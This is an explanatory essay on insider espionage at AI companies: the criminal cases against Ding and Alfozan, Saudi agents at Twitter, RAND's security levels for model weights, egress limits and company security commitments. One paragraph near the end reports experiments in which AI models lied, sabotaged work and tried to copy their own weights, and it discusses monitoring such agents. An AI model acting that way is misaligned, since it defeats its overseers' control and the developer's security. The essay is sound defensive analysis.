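AI companies' secrets are rarely classified, so American prosecutors can seldom use the Espionage Act against an engineer who copies them. They rely instead on laws about trade secrets, foreign agents and eavesdropping. These laws differ mainly in what prosecutors must prove about who was meant to benefit.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove about the beneficiary | Maximum prison term per count |
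|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage | The defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government | 15 years |
| Theft of trade secrets | The defendant meant someone other than the owner to profit | 10 years |
| Acting as a foreign agent without notifying the attorney general | The defendant acted under a foreign government's direction or control | 10 years |
| Intercepting private conversations | Nothing | 5 years |

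The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created the offences of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Letting every employee download a company's research would therefore make theft harder to prosecute as well as to prevent.

For theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must also show that the defendant knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. For economic espionage, the beneficiary can be a foreign government, its agent or an organisation it substantially controls. Helping a private Chinese company is not enough, but helping a state-controlled one can be. Prosecutors do not have to show that the foreign government asked for the theft.

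### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They would have helped a competitor build systems for training large models, but the charges did not concern model weights.

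By June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google apparently noticed nothing until December 2023, about 18 months after the first upload. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, based on the 2024 indictment, reports that an alert about some uploads led an internal investigator to question Ding, who said he had kept the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave.

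That week, prosecutors alleged, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office three times to make it look as if he was there. NDTV Profit describes the colleague as an intern and says Ding was pitching his company in China. He soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google then learned that he had presented his company at an investor conference, and the FBI obtained warrants to search his home and cloud account. A badge record shows only that somebody presented the badge, so it is weak evidence of where an employee was unless a camera or a colleague confirms it.

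The pace of the copying may explain some of the delay. A later indictment cited more than 1,000 files, which is roughly four a day if Ding copied them evenly over about 235 working days. The company in the ADAMS monitoring experiment logged about 1,000 actions per employee per day. Ding may instead have copied in bursts, which would have been easier to spot.

Ding could still get to the files after he was questioned. He downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, apparently after the interview. Cutting off his access to Google's network would not have stopped the download, because the files were already in his personal account.

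In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him on all seven espionage counts. The judge found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, Reuters reported in a story carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. A judge can overturn a verdict in this way only if no reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

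The prosecution had relied partly on Ding's application in late 2023 to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai. In it he wrote that he planned to help China reach computing power "on par with the international level". Prosecutors also argued that he meant to help two state-controlled organisations with an AI supercomputer and custom chips. The jury found this convincing. But people who apply for public money usually promise to serve the country, and a benefit to China's economy is not necessarily a benefit to its government. The timing also weakened the evidence, because Ding applied months after the year of uploads had ended and prosecutors had to show what he intended or knew when he took the secrets. The Next Web notes that prosecutors usually prove such intent with messages, payments or a documented relationship.

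The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a systematic and brazen theft. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

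By comparison, Jonathan Toebbe received more than 19 years for trying to sell submarine reactor secrets. Under American guidelines, the sentence for theft depends heavily on the owner's financial loss. When someone copies research, the owner still has the original, so the loss is hard to measure.

Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The government can impose sanctions without a jury verdict, so they do not restore the finding that Chhabria overturned.

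### Saudi agents at Twitter

Prosecutors had much better evidence that a foreign government was involved in an earlier case at Twitter. Saudi Arabia wanted information about its critics rather than technology. In a 2019 affidavit, FBI agent Letitia Wu alleged that a Saudi official had cultivated Twitter employees to get private user data that he could not obtain elsewhere.

One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, helped celebrities, journalists and other prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. The official met him on a tour of Twitter's San Francisco office in June 2014. In December they met again in London, where the official gave him a watch that Abouammo later advertised as worth $35,000.

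Within a week of the London meeting, Abouammo looked up the email address of a critic of the royal family who had more than a million followers, and he did so six more times by 24 February 2015. On 13 February the official sent $100,000 to a relative of Abouammo's in Beirut, and $9,963 of it reached Abouammo's American account on the day of the last lookup. Investigators used phone and bank records to compare the timing of the official's calls and payments with the lookups, much as the CIA and FBI team had compared Aldrich Ames's deposits with his lunches.

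Little of this would have looked suspicious at the time. Abouammo's job was to deal with important users, so he had an ordinary reason to talk to the official, and seven lookups in ten weeks would have been too few to stand out. But his job gave him no reason to see any user's private details, and Twitter's systems let him see them even though its rules prohibited it. An alert for lookups by staff who did not need the data could have caught his first lookup, and a technical restriction would have prevented it. Twitter has tightened access since December 2015.

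The other employee, Ali Alzabarah, was an engineer who helped keep the site running. Prosecutors alleged that he began working for Saudi Arabia in May 2015 and looked up more than 6,000 accounts. Western intelligence officials reportedly warned Twitter about him at the end of that year. Twitter questioned him and put him on leave, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day, out of reach of American prosecutors.

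Wu did not question Abouammo until October 2018, more than three years after he had left Twitter. She alleged that he emailed the FBI a false, backdated invoice that presented $100,000 from the official as a consulting fee. In August 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of acting as a Saudi agent, falsifying the invoice and other offences, and he later received a three-and-a-half-year sentence. An appeal court upheld the convictions in 2024. The Supreme Court then took up whether prosecutors could try the invoice charge in San Francisco when he had made the document in Seattle, a question that did not affect the finding that he had worked for Saudi Arabia.

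### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who worked at OpenAI from July 2025, with a single offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing anything, including model weights, or with acting for a foreign government.

The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. The FBI arrested Alfozan, a Saudi national, on 9 October.

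According to the complaint against him, cameras recorded him near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he had no authority to use the room. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that he had also used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives met. The complaint also alleges that between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask about building, installing and disguising a recorder.

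On 5 October, after the discovery, a camera in the room recorded Alfozan looking behind the television. The complaint alleges that on the same day security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his identity card, his wallet and a second, similar recorder.

The evidence from 5 October seems the strongest, because a new employee might ask where executives meet or walk past their conference room, but few people would have a reason to look behind that television. The camera worked rather like a decoy document. But no footage shows anyone installing the recorder, because the room had no camera in late September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man*. A picture caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* says the 5 October footage shows Alfozan planting the device, but OpenAI had found it five days earlier.

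OpenAI says that it used its own AI product to find out where the recorder came from and identify the employee. It did not respond when the Los Angeles Times asked for more information, and it has a commercial interest in crediting its product. An AI system might have searched a large volume of internal questions for people interested in that room. This would help shorten a list of candidates, though a keyword search might have done as well. It is also unclear whether OpenAI could see the questions from the wife's account, because the complaint does not name the chatbot.

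The staff found the recorder first. That gave OpenAI a room, an approximate date and a physical object to work from, so it did not need to screen its whole workforce.

OpenAI may also have been slower to detect the recording than the two days between installation and discovery suggest. The company recovered no files from the recorder's memory card, but in November prosecutors said that they had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, adds that prosecutors say the OpenAI recordings were made throughout September. If they are right, the recording had gone on for weeks before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

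The argument about Saudi Arabia has mostly been about whether Alfozan would flee. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that prosecutors found frequent messages on his phone to and from a member of the Saudi royal family, who was trying to recruit him for an AI project there. He was also applying to a leadership programme run by a foundation in Riyadh. He, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. After his arrest, the Saudi consulate booked an earlier flight for his wife and child and offered to pay his whole bond.

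His lawyers reply that he booked his flight before the case began and was about to start parental leave. They say his wife had to leave the United States by 12 October under immigration rules. He has been a permanent resident since 2020, has travelled to Saudi Arabia and back 20 times in five years, and expects to become an American citizen soon. The lawyers also say that the electronic devices prosecutors found in his home monitor heating, water use and the cat's litter box. One of them, William Pernik, pointed out that the charge is under a recording law and urged people not to draw conclusions from his client's nationality.

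One would expect an engineer thinking of moving home to be in contact with a recruiter and have a one-way ticket, whether or not he had recorded anyone. The consulate's offer is more unusual, but governments often help citizens jailed abroad. These facts are more relevant to whether he might flee than to whether anyone in Saudi Arabia directed him.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October and compared the consulate's offer to a "blank check". The following month prosecutors acknowledged that they knew of no evidence that the defendant was a spy or a foreign agent, or had stolen trade secrets. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted by The Times of Israel.

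At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. This may not contradict the earlier admission, because an engineer can have his employer's secrets without stealing them. Prosecutors also say the defence is wrong to assume their investigation is over. The day after the ruling, they asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

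OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data, but senior officials have presented the arrest as part of a contest over superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The charge is much narrower, and so easier to prove. Prosecutors do not have to show who was meant to receive the recordings, and the espionage case against Ding failed on that kind of question. They also do not have to show that the recorder captured anything, because the charge covers attempts.

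### Taking secrets to a competitor

Technology companies also accuse departing staff of taking secrets to rivals in the same country. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, shortly before resigning, and that he had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says it discovered the copying about two weeks later, when it reviewed its logs. The suit is civil, so xAI has to show only that its account is more likely than not. xAI does not accuse Li of working for a foreign state.

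Apple has made similar accusations against OpenAI. Mekelburg reports in *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role* that hundreds of Apple employees had moved to OpenAI. Apple alleges that one of them, Tang Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, transferred tens of thousands of confidential files to a personal computer. OpenAI denies Apple's claims and says it has no need for Apple's secrets. It has countersued, accusing Apple of stealing OpenAI's secrets and using unfair employment agreements to stop people leaving. Neither company has proved its claims in court.

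Apple sued in July 2026 and says it then learned some of the details through the pretrial exchange of evidence. A lawsuit can therefore uncover copying that an employer's own monitoring missed, but the employer must already have enough evidence to sue.

Theft for a competitor and theft for a foreign state may look identical to a security team at first. In both cases an employee might send files to a personal account or device, and the team may not learn the intended recipient until much later, if at all. The team therefore has to protect the files and preserve the records without waiting to find out.

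### Why known cases say little about the rest

The time between the first known act and its discovery varies widely.

| Person | First known or alleged act | Discovery | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | May 2022 | December 2023 | about 18 months |
| Ali Alzabarah | May 2015 | December 2015 | about 6 months |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan | September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | up to 4 weeks |
| Xuechen Li | July 2025 | August 2025 | about 2 weeks |

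Only the dates for Ding are supported by a criminal conviction. The others come from allegations, and Alfozan's interval depends on the prosecution's account of the September recordings.

Most of the evidence in these cases came from existing records, such as upload logs, account lookups and camera footage. The records were most useful once investigators knew whom or what to look for. Outside interests were common. Ding was starting a company, Li had allegedly accepted another job, Abouammo was taking money from an official, and Alfozan was in touch with a recruiter. But many loyal engineers in Silicon Valley have side projects and talk to recruiters, so an outside interest is a poor sign of spying. An undisclosed second job or a large payment from a foreign official is much rarer, and an employer could reasonably ask about it.

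Departures probably make some thefts easier to find. Google learned about Ding's company only after he had resigned, and xAI brought its case after Li had left. Employers have good reason to check what departing staff have copied, but a covert agent who intends to stay for years doesn't prompt that check. Companies may also dismiss a suspect quietly to avoid embarrassment or disclosing more secrets in court, so some detected cases never become public.

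Known cases can also make detection look faster than it is. Suppose 200 insiders start stealing at the same time. Half copy large amounts and have a 20% chance of being caught each month. The other half take a little at a time and have a 1% chance. After a year, about 93 of the first group and 11 of the second would have been caught, so most of the known cases would come from the group that is caught quickly.

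| After one year | Caught | Not caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 who copy large amounts | 93 | 7 |
| 100 who take a little at a time | 11 | 89 |

Of the 200 insiders, 104 would have been caught, after a little over four months on average, and about nine in ten of those would have copied large amounts. The other 96 would still be at work, nearly all of them the patient kind. A company that studied only the insiders it caught might mistakenly conclude that it usually catches thieves within months.

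## Protecting model weights from people with access

Model weights are probably the most valuable thing an insider at an AI company could take, although the charges against Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan do not concern them. Weights are easier to guard than most secrets in one respect, because a person can memorise a conversation or photograph a page but cannot memorise a trillion numbers.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with more than 30 security and AI experts to examine how companies could prevent the theft of model weights. The weights are the product of everything that makes a model expensive, including the data, computing power and training methods. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs and needs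 only computers to run the model and a description of how its parts fit together, which he might be able to infer from the stolen file. By contrast, Soviet scientists who received Klaus Fuchs's papers still had to produce plutonium and build a bomb.

People can use model weights without opening the file, unlike secret papers, which they have to read. A researcher or customer sends the model a question and gets an answer, while the file stays on the company's servers. So although many staff and programs need to use the weights, very few need to copy them.

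RAND mentions two leaks of models that were arguably among the best of their time. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody soon posted them online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed copy of one of its models. Both companies lost control of their weights by giving copies to other people, though neither leak looks like espionage.

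### Limiting who can copy the weights

A company first has to find every copy of its model weights. Researchers may make extra copies for convenience, and securing the main server does not protect a forgotten copy on another machine. RAND recommends keeping the weights in a few centrally managed places where staff cannot duplicate them. A new full copy, such as one for another data centre, would need approval from several people, including a senior executive.

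RAND also suggests limiting how many people have each kind of access. About 20 could make copies, 50 could work directly on the weights in an isolated network, and 100 could run their own code on the weights but take out only small amounts of data. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is a covert agent, and agents are no more likely than anyone else to get access. The chance that a group of n people includes at least one agent is then:

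1 − 0.999ⁿ

For 1,000 people this is 63%, for 50 it is 5%, and for 20 it is 2%. The real benefit of cutting access is smaller, because a foreign service that learns who the 20 are will concentrate on them. Still, a security team can get to know 20 people properly. Some experts told RAND that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

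Tight limits on who can read the weights are practical only if everyone else can work without reading them. Customers only need to send text and get text back. Researchers who adjust a model need more, and RAND suggests giving them a few functions that the security team has reviewed. The reviewers have to consider repeated use, because a function that returned one weight at a time could eventually reveal the whole file. For research that needs complete freedom, RAND suggests an isolated room with no outside connections, where nobody may bring storage devices in or out. Popular software for debugging models and studying how they work gives its users full access to the weights, so a company would have to replace it or move it into such a room.

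Whoever writes the code for the approved functions could still add a way around the limits. Two-person authorisation makes this harder, because a sensitive action takes effect only when a second person approves it. RAND stresses that staff must have no way to bypass the rule, such as an option to force a change through in an emergency. For stronger protection, it adds a delay of at least 24 hours. The delay gives more people time to see the change, and stops an attacker who controls two employees' computers from proposing and approving it overnight.

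The main weakness of two-person authorisation is that a colleague may approve a request without reading it. Prosecutors alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge for him at Google, and approving a friend's routine-looking request may seem an even smaller favour. Choosing the second person from a different team and giving them enough time to read the request would help.

Encryption usually protects weights only while a computer stores or transmits them. To run the model, the computer has to decrypt them, and its administrator might then be able to read them. Confidential computing addresses this with a protected area in the hardware. The key that decrypts the weights never leaves this area, which runs only code that the company has checked and signed. The code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the answer.

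The experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing. In mid-2024, however, RAND did not consider the versions for AI chips ready for everyday use, and those versions did not protect against someone who could physically tamper with the hardware. Confidential computing also fails if an insider gets malicious code signed, so it depends on two-person authorisation.

### How long it would take to steal a model

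An egress limit, or cap on outgoing data, is useful if the other controls fail. A model with a trillion parameters, as engineers call the individual numbers, takes up 1 terabyte if each needs one byte. At 1 megabyte a second, the time to copy it out is:

10¹² bytes / 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

At a tenth of that speed, copying the full file takes about 116 days, but a thief may not need all of it. RAND warns that models still work well when each parameter is stored in only four bits, or half a byte. Many models also consist of parts that specialise in different inputs, so even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

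| What leaves | Size | At 1 megabyte a second | At 0.1 megabytes a second | At 50 gigabytes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy, one byte per parameter | 1,000 gigabytes | 12 days | 116 days | 20 years |
| Compressed copy, half a byte per parameter | 500 gigabytes | 6 days | 58 days | 10 years |
| A quarter of the compressed copy | 125 gigabytes | 35 hours | 14 days | 2.5 years |

RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than its file. It also accepts that limits on outbound data may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. For example, a compressed model with 100 billion parameters would take up 50 gigabytes and could leave the network in 14 hours at 1 megabyte a second.

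The last column of the table uses RAND's example of a strict limit, 5% of the size of the weights per year. Google took about 18 months to notice Ding's uploads. In that time, a thief limited to 0.1 megabytes a second could have taken the full terabyte more than four times. Under the 5% limit, which is 50 gigabytes a year, the thief would have taken 75 gigabytes, less than the size of any copy in the table.

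A company has to apply the limit to everyone's combined total. RAND suggests that approved researchers might each take out 1 gigabyte a month, with no more than 50 such accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, but 50 accounts could remove it in 20 months, and the smallest copy in the table in two and a half months. For the same kind of access, RAND also gives the example of a total limit of less than 1% of the weights per year, which for this model is less than 10 gigabytes. The individual allowances add up to 600 gigabytes a year, so a company with a model this size couldn't use both figures.

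The experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The difference in how much text servers need to send helps explain the disagreement. A limit of 50 gigabytes a year allows about 1.6 kilobytes, or roughly 260 words of English, a second. That might be enough for a small research team, but a popular chatbot produces far more. A company could set a strict limit on its research servers and a looser one on the servers that answer customers, but the looser limit would protect the copies of the weights there less well. RAND wants more research before anyone settles on a threshold.

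Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. A drive that writes 500 megabytes a second could copy the full terabyte in about 33 minutes and would fit in a pocket, whereas Brian Regan needed a gym bag for his 20,000 pages. Defences include guards, locked rooms, searches and a ban on personal devices. RAND also suggests removing or sealing the ports on the servers. At higher security levels, it recommends enough guards and checks that even two people working together cannot reach the machines without further approval.

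Egress limits give a company time to notice a theft, but it also needs logs that the people using the weights cannot change. Otherwise, an administrator who can both copy the file and edit the log can hide the theft. RAND's strongest version of this safeguard sends log entries through a one-way connection to a separate network, so nobody on the weight servers can alter them afterwards.

Monitoring a weight server is also easier than monitoring a whole workforce, because the server should do only a few things. RAND suggests listing the expected kinds of traffic and investigating everything else. At the false-alarm rate used earlier, a group of 50 people would produce about one false alarm a month, compared with three a day for a workforce of 3,000.

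A company can also use fake weights as decoys. RAND recommends them but notes that many experts consider them ineffective.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND groups these measures into five security levels, each based on the most capable attacker a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures from all lower levels.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it asks on insiders |
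|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training, access according to role, a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, logs that staff cannot edit; insiders are not part of the threat it covers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Background checks, screening every six months for people with access, two-person authorisation, no direct reading of the weights |
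| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Reliability checks like those for nuclear weapons staff, occasional integrity tests, hardware egress limits |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works on the system alone, several people approve any data that leaves, protection for staff whom someone might threaten |

RAND describes SL3 as protection against "insider threats", and gives disgruntled employees as an example. But a covert agent backed by a foreign intelligence service would have the help of the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop. A company at SL3 may therefore be well protected against a resentful engineer and still be vulnerable to an agent like Ana Montes.

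The higher levels also require more independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. In 2024 RAND thought that no company could yet reach SL5 and that getting there might take five years. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

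SL3 also includes training staff to recognise and report worrying behaviour. RAND cites the Defense Department study of convicted employees, in which Jaros and colleagues found that people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. This is a reason to make reporting easy, but the figure doesn't show how often loyal employees cause the same concern.

### What the companies have promised

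In October 2024, Anthropic planned controls on insiders for its ASL-3 standard, a level on its own scale for more dangerous models (reproduced in Anthropic, 2026). Nobody would have permanent, high-level access to the weights. Staff who needed temporary access would have to give a reason, use a hardware security key and get another employee's approval. In a May 2025 report on the standard, Anthropic listed egress limits and two-party authorisation among its measures, and said they were meant to protect the weights from attackers other than states.

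The same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic still aimed to stop ordinary employees, such as a disgruntled engineer, but no longer claimed that ASL-3 would stop a covert agent. The change was honest about a difficult problem, although Anthropic made it just as it was putting the standard into practice.

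Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this must include any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also run data centres for AI developers. The scope of the promise therefore depends partly on whether Anthropic counts a cloud provider's staff as insiders, because the promise does not cover sophisticated insiders.

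Anthropic's old policy set out the security that each level of AI capability would require and included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that every developer have security of roughly SL4 once AI can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. It also recommends that developers be able to show that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access could not use that access to do catastrophic harm, and that the controls apply to everyone, including the chief executive.

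Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone, because it fears that less careful competitors would then overtake it. It does promise to delay development if necessary when it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. On its own, it plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders. It also plans ambitious security research, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) records that two projects had begun by April.

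OpenAI applies extra security during development to models that have reached, or are expected to reach, the "Critical" level on its own scale, even if it never releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from the first half of 2026, quotes and welcomes this rule but finds the details of the extra measures vague or missing. It adds that companies may never test some internal models, such as versions without safety features, so nobody would know they had reached the threshold. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. The 2025 version recommends SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for those that could automate it. The framework covers sophisticated insiders only implicitly, through RAND's definition of SL4.

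Outside estimates put the leading AI companies at or below SL3. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some much lower. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that aims to make SL5 available to American AI companies by 2028. A year after Thiergart's estimate, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at about SL3. Neither estimate comes from an audit, and the companies have good reason not to publish the details needed to check them.

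The essay also describes recent lapses at Anthropic, including one in April 2026 in which unauthorised people reportedly reached Mythos Preview, a limited-release model, through a contractor's access. No weights seem to have left the company, but the incident shows that unauthorised people can gain access through outside staff. The essay credits Anthropic with some SL4 measures, including approved lists of software. It notes that Anthropic enforces its egress limits through the network instead of hardware, which in principle makes them easier for an administrator to change.

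AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a company's systems, can also be insiders, because they may have the same access as staff. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out that government insider programmes mostly define an insider as a person, so their checks may not cover AI. In experiments, models have lied, sabotaged work and tried to copy their own weights, though the paper accepts that this does not prove they would do so in normal use. It recommends testing models under hostile conditions, monitoring them continuously and limiting the harm they could do if both fail. The paper exaggerates when it calls the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. A company can record everything an agent does at work and test it thousands of times before giving it access, which it couldn't do with an employee. But an agent can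 work much faster than a person, and copies of it may share the same fault. Egress limits and two-person authorisation should help against both, provided the second approver is not another copy of the same model.

### Why research ideas are harder to protect

AI companies also have secrets about how to build better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a separate RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains that between 2012 and 2023 improved methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. A rival who obtained several years' worth of such ideas could save a great deal of time and money.

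The controls for weights mostly rely on the size of the file, but an important idea may fit into ten lines of code, or about 500 bytes. Even the limit of 50 gigabytes a year would let that through in a third of a second, and an employee could also just remember it. Ideas are also scattered among code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, so a company cannot put them all on one guarded server. Many researchers need to understand a method to improve it, whereas they can use weights without reading them.

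The study lists 44 ways an outsider could obtain ideas. Experts consulted for the study rated the routes that rely on people as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Employees might accidentally give something away at a conference or in casual conversation, and no technical control would stop them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five security levels for ideas, matching those for weights. The lowest two are mostly good practice that many companies may already follow. The third adds an insider-threat programme and formal rules for classifying information. At the top two levels, a company might need isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A company could reasonably protect its weights strongly and its ideas much less, though someone who steals the weights may also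 be able to work out some of the methods behind them.

Compartmentalisation is the main defence at every level above the first, with the same benefits and drawbacks as in the Manhattan Project. But ideas lose value as other researchers discover or publish them, so keeping an idea secret for a year may be worthwhile even if keeping it secret for ten is impossible.

### What a company needs the state for

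A company can adopt several methods that governments use against spies. It can check applicants' records, monitor its own systems, plant decoys and mark copies of documents. If something leaks, it can use its logs to list possible suspects. It can remove a suspect's access on much less evidence than a court would need, which is perhaps its greatest advantage over the police.

A company cannot intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages, offer asylum to a defector or search an employee's home. Leads from outside exposed many of the spies described earlier, from Fuchs to Jonathan Toebbe, and a company that relies entirely on its own monitoring has to do without such leads. It should at least know whom to call and how to receive a secret warning without telling everyone in the security team.

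Companies also cannot grant security clearances. Thiergart argues that the American clearance process is too slow for the industry, and it excludes almost everyone who is not a citizen. For SL4, RAND recommends that companies get support from counterintelligence agencies, if they can, to check the few people with direct access to weights. For SL5, it expects companies to need help from the national security agencies.

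Much of the help available in 2026 is advice, such as CISA and NPSA guidance on insider threats. The FBI can investigate when a company reports a suspected theft. Reports that the bureau is short of staff are disputed. Either way, a company should preserve its own records, because the system may delete old logs before investigators arrive.

Thiergart suggests that the government could reward good security with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules, and pay experts to test companies' defences. These incentives seem easier to introduce than a new clearance system. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also recommends government money and expertise for the most dangerous internal models, but found no sign that Washington would force companies to act.

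### The cost to research and staff

Tighter security can slow research down. Every approval takes time, and a researcher who cannot look at the weights directly may miss a fault. RAND acknowledges that SL4 requires significant sacrifices of productivity and convenience. Thiergart thinks that compartmentalisation as strict as the government's would be prohibitively expensive, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

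This objection has a good answer for weights. Most staff do not need to copy them, so well-designed tools could spare nearly everyone the strictest rules. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes starting with the internal models that pose the greatest risk and regularly asking staff how new controls affect their work. A company could then learn on a small scale how much the controls hinder work. The answer is much weaker for research ideas, because the rules would keep apart the people who most need to discuss those ideas.

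Strict rules could also drive away foreign talent. Thiergart reports that a very high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not American citizens, and that some of them are irreplaceable. A rule that reserved access to weights for citizens would remove these people from important work and encourage them to join a competitor abroad. It would also miss American-born agents like Theodore Hall.

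Controls on what people can do, rather than on who they are, largely avoid this problem. An egress limit works the same way whatever the nationality of the person copying the file, and two-person authorisation does not single anyone out. Some personal checks are still reasonable for the 20 people who can make copies. For example, a foreign state might threaten their relatives. The company should offer help instead of treating those relatives as evidence of disloyalty.

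The objection that monitoring deters whistleblowers is harder to answer. An employee who believes that the company is hiding a danger may collect documents and contact a regulator or journalist. A monitoring system may not be able to distinguish this from the early stages of theft. If the company logs everything, managers may also be able to find out who made an anonymous complaint. Even a fair company could discourage people from reporting problems by watching them closely.

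Anthropic has set up a separate channel for complaints that it is not following its safety policy. Staff can report anonymously and choose who receives the report, including a board member if the complaint concerns the executive in charge of the policy. The company promises to investigate, protect people from retaliation and update the board every quarter. In March 2026 it published changes that let employees ask informally about possible violations. RAND also recommends telling staff how to contact outside authorities, such as the FBI, about suspected illegitimate access in case a senior manager is involved.

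These channels are useful, but their promise of anonymity depends on limits on who can search the logs. A company could require approval from someone outside management before investigators look at contacts with the complaints channel, a regulator or a lawyer. It should also record each search, so that a board member or outside reviewer can check whether managers are using the insider programme to find critics. Controls on weights threaten whistleblowers much less than monitoring of research ideas does. A whistleblower may need a memo or a test result but has little reason to copy a terabyte of weights. A system that protects ideas has to monitor the documents and conversations he would use as evidence.
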